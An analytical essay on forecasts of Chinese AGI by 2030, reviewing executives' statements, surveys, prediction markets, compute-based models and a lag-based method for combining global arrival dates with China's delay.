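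In September Tang reported some progress on self-improvement. An agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of adapting a smaller model to Chinese chips, which took two weeks and increased how much work the chips could handle 3.2 times. According to Yicai, Tang thought full recursive self-improvement was still a long way off, but that a small version of the loop was already running, because each completed task could help to train the next model. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Inc. Russia reports that Zhipu set aside about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of its $5 billion fundraising for new GLM models and a "fully self-training system". The two share one budget, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to the self-training system.

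Over the year, Tang became more specific about how to reach general AI and defined it more strictly, but he did not name a year for reaching it. The stricter definition could have hidden any change in his expected date.

In a July 2024 interview, Liang said AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would come within his lifetime. The two-year date has passed. In May 2026, according to the unconfirmed record of his meeting with investors, he no longer gave a range. According to a collection of his remarks on Ifeng, he said he will certainly achieve AGI as long as he can keep his team stable. This is the most confident statement by any of the company heads, but also one of the hardest to test, because it gives no date and no longer applies if important researchers leave.

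Liang was more specific about the gap with the United States. He wanted DeepSeek to help cut it to six months and then to three, using a fraction of the computing power. This implies that in May he thought the gap was longer than six months. Several estimates published at the time were shorter, including Epoch AI's average of four months for open models. Liang did not say how he measured the gap, but his view deserves some weight because he knows his own unreleased models and has good reason to study his competitors' models closely.

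### An old survey of researchers

A survey can avoid some of the problems of executives' statements because respondents answer the same question, can stay anonymous, and most have nothing to sell. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied. Overall, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 45 years.

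The answers differed greatly by region. Researchers from Asia expected it in 30 years, or about 2046, and those from North America in 74 years. Respondents who had studied in China expected it in 28 years. At least at that time, researchers from China seem to have had shorter timelines than Americans, although the Chinese are usually portrayed as calmer about AI.

The result is weak evidence of what researchers in China's laboratories think today. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, so a Peking University graduate working at Google in California counted as Asian. The sample also included few Chinese graduates. Opinions have changed quickly since then. Between the same team's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the overall median date moved 13 years earlier, before reasoning models or capable agents existed.

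When the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about full automation of labour instead of tasks, the median forecast rose from 45 years to 122. Respondents evidently did not treat the questions as equivalent, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can logically also do every job. Given how much the wording changed their answers, the difference between Lee's "tasks" and Chen's "labour" seems unremarkable.

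### Reasons to sound hopeful or gloomy

Zhu's complaint that companies use AGI to raise money is easiest to check at Zhipu, because Zhipu has a share price. Tang dated his memo 11 July, three days after some of the company's early shareholders became free to sell. In it he promised to aim for AGI and not to chase quick revenue. On 14 July Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026) credited the shares' strength in a falling market to the company's focus on AI that rivals human intelligence. This shows that talk of AGI could be valuable even without a date that shareholders could hold Tang to. The timing does not prove that he wrote the memo for investors, and the shares later collapsed.

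In June 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's AI chief, said his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. This slightly strengthens the case that Tencent is interested in AGI, but Yao was describing a hope, not an existing group with its own chips. Responding to worries that Tencent was slow, he also compared AI with personal computers in the 1970s and called it "a long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). The comparison implies that most of the important work lies ahead, which is a useful message for a laboratory that started late and needs to recruit.

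Pessimism can also serve a speaker's interests, since those who want more chips have a reason to stress the gap. At AGI-Next, Tang said the government could help give talented people more time for real innovation, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry. Yet Tang's warning was awkward for a company that had just sold shares to the public, so it is more believable than a similar warning from a laboratory applying for a grant.

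Chinese executives might also avoid naming an early year for fear of alarming foreign governments, since a prediction of AGI in 2029 could be quoted in Washington as a reason for tighter export controls. Their statements contain little direct evidence of this motive. The January speakers met under the name AGI-Next and identified lithography as a bottleneck, which was unlikely to discourage controls on lithography machines. Geopolitechs points out that official caution can also cause alarm, because foreigners respond to the silence with guesses about a secret Manhattan Project.

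### Applying three tests

A usable forecast needs a definition, a date and a probability, and none of the statements about AGI has all three. Lin's is the only statement in the table with both a date and a numerical probability, but it is not about AGI, and "leading AI company" would need a definition before anyone could settle a bet on it.

If a forecast doesn't have to include a probability, Lee's and Chen's remain, because a share of tasks and the replacement of most labour are at least rough definitions. Lee gives a date of about 2028 and Chen gives 2035 at the earliest. Neither of them says that a Chinese company will get there first, or how soon one would follow. Robin Li and Zhang Yaqin gave even later dates, but they did so before most of the progress that a current forecast has to take into account.

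The evidence that China will have AGI by 2030 is one sentence from a university's summary of a conversation, and the evidence against it is two older forecasts and a remark by a DeepSeek researcher who was talking about jobs. This is too little to change an estimate much in either direction. The speakers know more about their own work than about the future, so their remarks about that work are better evidence. Lin knew where Alibaba's chips were going, and Liang knew in May that DeepSeek's ideas for continual learning did not yet work.

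Lin told a story at AGI-Next that may explain why people in his position avoid dates. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether, in three years, AI models would still use the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. They needed to know because a new chip takes about that long to produce. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Five years later, the models were still transformers and he was still at the company. He regretted not pushing the designers to go ahead.

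## Forecasts of AGI in China by 2030 and their weaknesses

There seems to be no published forecast of the chance that a Chinese developer will have AGI by 2030. Chinese executives rarely give a definition, a date and a probability together. Forecasting websites and expert panels collect all three, and they have produced many estimates of when AGI will arrive somewhere in the world. There are also several forecasts on related questions, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast of AGI in China by 2030.

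Besides those three things, a usable forecast for China would have to be about a Chinese developer, include a resolution rule for deciding whether the prediction came true, and draw on more than a handful of forecasters, ideally with a good record on similar questions.

### Forecasts about China

The best-constructed forecast about China comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In May 2023, two users posted the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The 136 forecasters put the chance at 83 per cent, and Metaculus declared the answer to be yes in May 2024, nineteen months before the deadline. The forecast met nearly every requirement of a fair standard, but it was about whether China would have a frontier laboratory, not AGI.

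Metaculus (2023) also collected forecasts of when "weakly general" AI would arrive if China did have such a laboratory. The median was April 2026. The system could come from any country, and "weakly general" is a lower standard than the site's main definition of general AI, so this date is not a forecast of Chinese AGI.

Other forecasts concern who will reach AGI first. About 60 traders have bet play money on the Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which lists several Western companies but no Chinese one. A Chinese winner would fall under "another specific company" (10 per cent), a government (9 per cent) or a university or non-profit body (0.7 per cent). The traders therefore gave China at most about 20 per cent, and probably much less, because those categories also include non-Chinese developers. If nobody has human-level AGI by 2030, the market pays out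 on whoever has made the most progress.

Only three traders have bet in Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?*, and they put the chance that either country will announce AGI by the end of 2030 at 60 per cent. The market doesn't forecast which country will be first, and an announcement counts even if scientists dispute it. In Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, ten traders gave a 40 per cent chance that China's leaders would embrace AGI before 2027. That forecast concerns Beijing's aims rather than what Chinese developers will achieve. The market requires at least three of five signs that the leaders have embraced AGI. One is an official AGI goal with a rough date, which the 2026 five-year plan does not contain.

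*Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* gives the United States a 70 per cent chance of creating transformative AI before China. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A commenter pointed out that the figure could apply in general or only if such AI arrives within 5 to 15 years. Under either reading, China could come second and still have it by 2030.

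Forecasts about leaderboards can be checked sooner than forecasts of AGI, but they cover less. In May 2026, traders in Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* put the chance at 8 per cent. For the market to resolve to yes, a Chinese model must score strictly higher than every other model on Arena's general text ranking. The Japanese version of the page, *中国企業は12月31日までに最高のAIモデルを手に入れるでしょうか?*, shows that people had traded less than $11,000, so a single trader could have moved the price. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the leaders on a major leaderboard, which would be easier to achieve because any of several leaderboards would count.

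#### Overtaking America

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) is the think-tank-style assessment that comes closest to the 2030 question. The company compared the two countries' funding, regulation, talent, computing power, models and use of AI, and found that China trailed or had no clear lead in each. It judged China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030.

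Like Lin Junyang's 20 per cent estimate, that judgement concerns overtaking, so it could be correct whether or not China has AGI in 2030. The analysts specified a lasting lead, so they could be right even if China reached AGI first and lost the lead a few months later. They also expected China to be a close second, and cited estimates that the race to AGI would end between 2030 and 2035. If both are right, Chinese AGI in about 2030 is quite possible.

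#### A fictional Chinese company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the race in much more detail. In its scenario, a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, competes with an American leader, and Chinese espionage is part of the contest. The scenario is useful for showing how a follower might catch up without discovering everything itself. But it is one of many possible futures, and the paper gives no separate probability for the Chinese part, so it does not provide a forecast for China.

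The title of AI 2027 has also misled people about the forecast date. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

| Subject | What settles it | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier laboratory in China before 2026 | Such a laboratory exists | 136 | 2023–24 | 83%; came true |
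| Weakly general AI, if China has that laboratory | First such system anywhere | Not stated | 2023–25 | Median April 2026 |
| First to reveal human-level AGI | First to reveal it, or most progress by 2030 | About 60 | Not stated | No Chinese company named |
| China or the US announcing AGI | Either announces by end of 2030 | 3 | Not stated | 60% |
| China's leaders embracing AGI before 2027 | Three of five signs | 10 | Not stated | 40% |
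| A Chinese model leading Arena in 2026 | Highest score, with no tie | Not stated | May 2026 | 8% |
| China lastingly surpassing the US by 2030 | No formal rule | One team | May 2025 | "Unlikely" |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | No formal rule | Five writers | April 2025 | No probability for China |

### How forecasters date AGI anywhere

A forecast of AGI in China has to start from forecasts for the whole world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. It leaves out comparisons between countries, which is a further sign of how little forecasting work there is on China.

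#### Surveys and panels

Surveys draw on people who know the technology, but their answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also cite evidence, from a small set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast.

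The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel study, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The prediction comes true when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

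In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median expected year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had a median of 2047. These dates are late partly because the definition is demanding. A system that beat nearly every accountant and lawyer but only 80 per cent of architects would not meet it.

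#### Crowds

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much earlier date. In mid-2026, about 1,900 of them gave a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system to be built, tested and publicly announced, with a 50% chance that it arrives between March 2028 and October 2036. The system has to meet four conditions, including passing a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and using a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

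Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms tend to produce earlier dates because they need conditions somebody can check, which makes the target narrower than most ideas of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, also criticises the Metaculus definition. However, the robot condition could make the Metaculus date later. If AI mastered office work before robots could assemble the car, many people would say AGI had arrived while the Metaculus question remained open.

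#### Computing power and trends

Other forecasters estimate how much computing AGI would require and when somebody will have that much. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known model of this kind, Biological Anchors, which used the human brain as one guide to the amount required. In simplified form, the calculation is

years to AGI = log₁₀(*F*_needed ÷ *F*_now) ÷ *g*

*F* is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for better software, and *g* is how many factors of ten *F* gains each year. In an invented example where AGI needs ten billion times as much computing as today's best model, it is 20 years away if *g* is 0.5 and 10 years away if *g* is 1. A modest change in the growth rate can therefore move the date by a decade. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

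Forecasters can also extrapolate from trends in AI capabilities. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later data suggested faster growth. Sarma and colleagues calculate that agents could handle week-long projects by the late 2020s at the slower rate, or by late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster one. This method depends on the trend continuing, and it cannot by itself show that a good software agent is generally intelligent.

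#### Why the dates disagree

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) compares three forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Kokotajlo's forecasting group predicts an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's human programmers, which Kokotajlo himself expects in 2028. The expert panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. Much of the disagreement comes from treating an automated coder as the same thing as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every office job.

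Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. Some expect more computing power and gradual improvements to be enough, while others think current models lack something basic, such as an understanding of cause and effect. They also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development and how long a capable system will take to change the economy.

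### How to build a forecast for China

A forecast for China has to combine the chance that AGI first arrives in each year with the chance that a Chinese developer follows soon enough. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that AGI first arrives anywhere in year *t*, and *L* is the Chinese lag in whole years, then

P(China has AGI by the end of 2030) = Σ *p*(*t*) × P(*L* ≤ 2030 − *t*), for *t* = 2027, …, 2030.

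In an invented example, the chances of first arrival are 10 per cent in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030. With no lag, all four years count, and the chance of AGI in China by 2030 is 44 per cent. With a lag of one year, a first arrival in 2030 comes too late, which leaves 34 per cent. With a lag of three years, only a first arrival in 2027 counts, so the chance is 10 per cent.

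The calculation so far assumes that China always follows. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that whoever reaches AGI first is Chinese, and that this chance is the same every year. In those cases the lag does not matter. With a one-year lag in the other cases, the total becomes

0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 34% = 35%.

This adds only one percentage point. With a three-year lag, it adds more than three points and brings the total to 13.4 per cent. The possibility of a Chinese breakthrough therefore raises the estimate most for people who think China would otherwise follow slowly.

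A stricter definition of AGI makes a larger difference. Suppose the definition included physical work, and the chances of AGI first arriving in each of the same four years were only 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent.

| Lag when China follows | Ordinary definition | With a 10% chance that China is first | Stricter definition | Stricter, with a 10% chance that China is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
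| One year | 34% | 35% | 12% | 13% |
| Three years | 10% | 13% | 2% | 4% |

The estimates range from 2 to 44 per cent, although every cell uses the same method. They are lower if "by 2030" means before 2030 begins. For example, under the ordinary definition, with a one-year lag and no chance of China being first, the estimate falls from 34 to 22 per cent.

#### Putting in real forecasts

The same method can be applied to published forecasts: with a one-year lag, China has AGI by the end of 2030 if anyone has it by the end of 2029. Linear interpolation between the dates by which Metaculus forecasters saw a 25 and a 50 per cent chance of AGI gives about a 42 per cent chance by the end of 2029. The expert panel's figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI anywhere by 2039 (80 per cent of 25 per cent), so the chance by the end of 2029 must be well below 20 per cent.

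World forecasts also change quickly. In October 2025 the Metaculus median was June 2033, and the same calculation would have put China's chance at about 31 per cent. The estimate for China rose by some eleven points in well under a year, although the assumed Chinese lag stayed the same.

Estimates of the lag vary less, but they also depend on the method. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 1.3 to 1.7 years to reach the leader's present level. DeepSeek was about that far behind in May, according to the unconfirmed transcript of its investor meeting. On tests, however, Chinese models have usually been only months behind. One year is a reasonable middle case, though nobody has measured the lag for AGI itself.

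### Where the inputs can fail

#### No agreed target

The definition of AGI affects how far China lags behind the leaders, as well as the date. Chinese developers might follow quickly in coding, where they already have competitive models, and slowly in a field where the leaders' training data is secret. Under the Metaculus definition, China's large robot industry might help it reach AGI first. Under the expert panel's cost limit, a system could be affordable compared with American wages but too expensive compared with Chinese ones.

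Some prediction markets avoid defining AGI by having traders bet on who will announce it. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 per cent chance of announcing AGI within the following year. An announcement is easy to verify, but a company can announce AGI for publicity or keep quiet to avoid attention. Zhu Songchun already calls Tong Tong, a simulated child, an AGI agent, so a market that relies on an organisation's own announcement could pay out on such a claim.

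#### Hidden research

A company will probably build AGI before the public knows about it. Secrecy in America would make China's lag look shorter than it was, as it may already do on today's tests. The lag would look longer if a Chinese company delayed its announcement, which it might do to avoid new export controls or because Beijing wanted to keep the model in China. Forecasters could then wrongly conclude that China had failed to build AGI.

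Outsiders cannot make the same allowance for secrecy for American and Chinese companies. American companies have more computing power for private experiments, but they tell investors and customers a great deal. Chinese companies publish more of their models but rarely reveal how many chips they have or how they divide them.

#### A lag that changes at the breakthrough

AGI might be easier to copy than today's models if the key idea turned out to be simple, or if somebody stole it. It might be harder to copy if developing it depended on AI systems doing most of the research.

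A hypothetical leader is 24 months of ordinary research away from AGI, and its follower is 30 months away. The leader then builds an AI assistant that doubles its research speed, and reaches AGI in 12 months. If the follower builds an equally useful assistant six months later, it needs 18 months in total and is still only six months behind. If it lacks the chips to run one, it needs the full 30 months, and the lag grows to 18. In either case, the two companies could have looked six months apart on every test before the leader built its assistant.

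In a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 46 per cent expected the ability to build frontier AI to still be limited to a few actors in 2035. The other 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Even if the majority is right, the spread could come after 2030.

#### Export policy and finance

Any single estimate of China's lag is especially doubtful because the lag depends on how the United States applies its rule on rented chips. It might be six months if Washington grants many licences, but 18 months might be more realistic if it refuses most of them. Using the invented probabilities from earlier, and spreading arrivals evenly through each year, the chance of AGI in China by 2030 is 39 per cent with the shorter lag and 28 per cent with the longer one. Publishing both figures would be more useful than publishing their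 average, because readers could choose between them once the policy became clear.

A financial slump could leave Chinese companies unable to buy chips and also slow the American leader, which would lower the chance of first arrival in every year. A forecaster who estimated the date and the lag separately, then combined them as if they were independent, would miss that a slump affects both. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on stated policies and investments, but this approach has not yet produced a prominent forecast for China.

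#### Too few people who know both subjects

Forecasting AGI in China requires knowledge of AI research, Chinese companies and American trade policy. People at Chinese laboratories know the research and the companies well but often have reasons to keep quiet. Forecasting websites attract people who are good with probabilities, but many of these forecasters depend on English translations and news reports.

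Low participation suggests a shortage of forecasts about who will develop general AI, though it does not prove it. As of mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI on Metaculus, but only 98 had forecast who would develop it first. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts about which countries will lead in AI research, chips, software and skilled workers. These are useful, but someone still has to turn them into a forecast of general AI.

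### How good have forecasters been?

Forecasters have recently mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, allowing 6 to 18 months would have worked fairly well.

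Todd's forecasts were also too slow. In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused the article of accepting company leaders' hype. The sources of progress it relied on, such as pre-training and software that lets models work as agents, have continued to produce gains so far. But the abilities it projected for the end of 2026 by extrapolating existing trends were too low.

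AI also nearly reached the expert panel's forecast months early. In spring 2026, the panel's members forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Earlier forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters also did fairly well on tests of software engineering and computer use. They badly underestimated only the score on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62 per cent when the actual score was 82. These forecasts covered only one year, and a small error in the rate of progress grows less over one year than over five.

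Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's model with correctly predicting that computing power would drive progress, but considers its date for AGI, in the early 2050s, about twenty years too late. Nobody can check that date until AGI arrives, but progress since 2020 has been faster than the model assumed, and Cotra had already moved the estimate to 2040 by 2022.

These errors do not justify moving every date earlier without limit. The Metaculus median moved two years later in the year to February 2026, then moved earlier again. Metaculus users also gave even odds of weakly general AI by April 2026 if China had a frontier laboratory. China did have one, but the question was still open in mid-2026. Of the 69 forecasts the State of AI Report has graded since 2018, 33 were correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Only two of its ten predictions for the past year were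 fully correct, so its bare forecast of "AGI 2027" deserves little weight.

Chinese progress has been both faster and slower than people expected. Forecasters had left a 17 per cent chance that the frontier laboratory would not arrive by the 2026 deadline, but it arrived well before then. In January 2026 Tang Jie warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, but it then narrowed on some tests. However, in May 2025 Recorded Future used rankings based on users' preferences to estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind, while Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of six to ten months for open models on cyber tasks through most of that year. Anyone who applied the shorter estimate to serious agent work would probably have overestimated Chinese models.

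Forecasters' record of underestimating AI is stronger evidence about when AGI will first arrive anywhere in the world than about how far China will lag. If AGI arrived a year earlier than forecasters expected, that would exactly cancel a one-year Chinese lag, and the probability in the invented example would return to 44 per cent. But AGI might arrive early because American laboratories had automated their own research, and China could then be further behind than usual.

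### A range is more useful than a date

One objection is that governments often have to act on poor forecasts, and a rough estimate is better than none. Sarma and colleagues make a strong version of this argument. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the consequences would be so serious. Chinese AGI could likewise be important enough to plan for even if the chance of it arriving by 2030 were only 10 per cent.

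This is a good argument for publishing a range of probabilities, but it doesn't justify saying that China will have AGI in 2029. In the invented example, 2028 and 2029 are the most likely years up to 2030 for AGI to arrive anywhere, yet each has only a 12 per cent chance, and there is a 56 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2030. The Metaculus median of November 2030 also sounds too precise when people quote it alone, because the forecasters put half the probability outside a range of eight and a half years.

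A range as wide as 2 to 44 per cent would be of little use to an official without the assumptions behind each end. An official who knows that the low figure requires a strict definition of AGI and a three-year lag can decide whether those assumptions suit the decision at hand. A loose definition might suit planning for cyberattacks, because a system could be dangerous long before it could do every office job. Planning for mass unemployment would require a stricter definition and an estimate of how fast employers will use the technology.

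Forecasters could also predict events that can be checked sooner. CSET's *Future Indices* describes using crowd forecasts of near-term trends to judge which of several longer-term scenarios is becoming more likely. For China, useful questions would include whether the lag on private tests exceeds nine months at the end of 2027, and whether a Chinese laboratory publishes a working method of continual learning by then. Another would be whether AI does more than half of the research at a leading developer, which Sarma and colleagues suggest as a reason to abandon assumptions of slow progress. The answers would come in time to revise the 2030 estimate and would begin to show which forecasters understand China.
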